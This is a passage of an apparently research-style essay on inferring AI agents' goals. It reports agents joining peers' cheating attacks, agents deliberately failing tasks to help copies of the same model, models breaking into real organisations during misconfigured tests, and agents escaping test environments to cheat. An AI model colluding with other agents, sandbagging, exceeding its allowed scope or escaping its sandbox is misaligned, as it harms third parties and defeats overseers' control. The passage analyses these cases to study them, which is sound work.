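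In that reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined anyway because they thought helping the others cheat would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, quotes an agent that recognised another's actions as malicious and decided not to take part.

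Agents running on the same model have the same input-output table. If one refused to take part and another joined in, they may have read different things beforehand, or the operator's software may have drawn different tokens from the same probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an agent's goals become very difficult to measure once agents react to one another. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese sees another mouse walk away from the smell and has to decide whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. With a complete table, we could at least predict how the model would respond to any sequence of messages, because the messages are part of the input.

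Even then, we could disagree about whose goals the table describes. Suppose an agent deliberately fails its task so that another agent running on the same model can pass. If each agent has its own goals, the first has made a sacrifice. If the goals belong to the model, it has only traded one passing score for another. Both accounts fit the same rows, but they raise different concerns. A developer who accepted the first would look for whatever makes agents generous to each other, while one who accepted the second might expect copies of a model to work together whenever they could communicate.

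### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July 2026. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A cybersecurity test may ask a model to break into something, so a break-in alone is not evidence that the model wanted to exceed its instructions.

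The misconfiguration suggests that a model may have mistaken a real organisation for one of the test's targets and was trying to do what it was told. Alternatively, it may have realised the organisation was real and continued because it cared more about completing the task. The Decoder mentions other reports from Anthropic of agents that escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

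To decide between them, we could take the transcript up to just before the break-in and add a sentence saying that the organisation is real and outside the test. If the model stopped, that would support the innocent explanation. If it continued, it might be indifferent to the limits of the test, or it might think the new sentence was part of the exercise. We could add stronger evidence, such as a warning from the people running the test or records that obviously belonged to real customers, and see how much it took to make the model stop.

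This would still leave the problem of the two emergency dispatchers. One model might think the organisation was probably real but care only slightly about harming it. Another might think it was probably simulated but care a great deal about harming it if it was real. Both could stop at the same point as the evidence became stronger, so even a complete table might not distinguish them. A probe like the one Arghal and colleagues used for the grids could help by testing whether a model represents its target as real.
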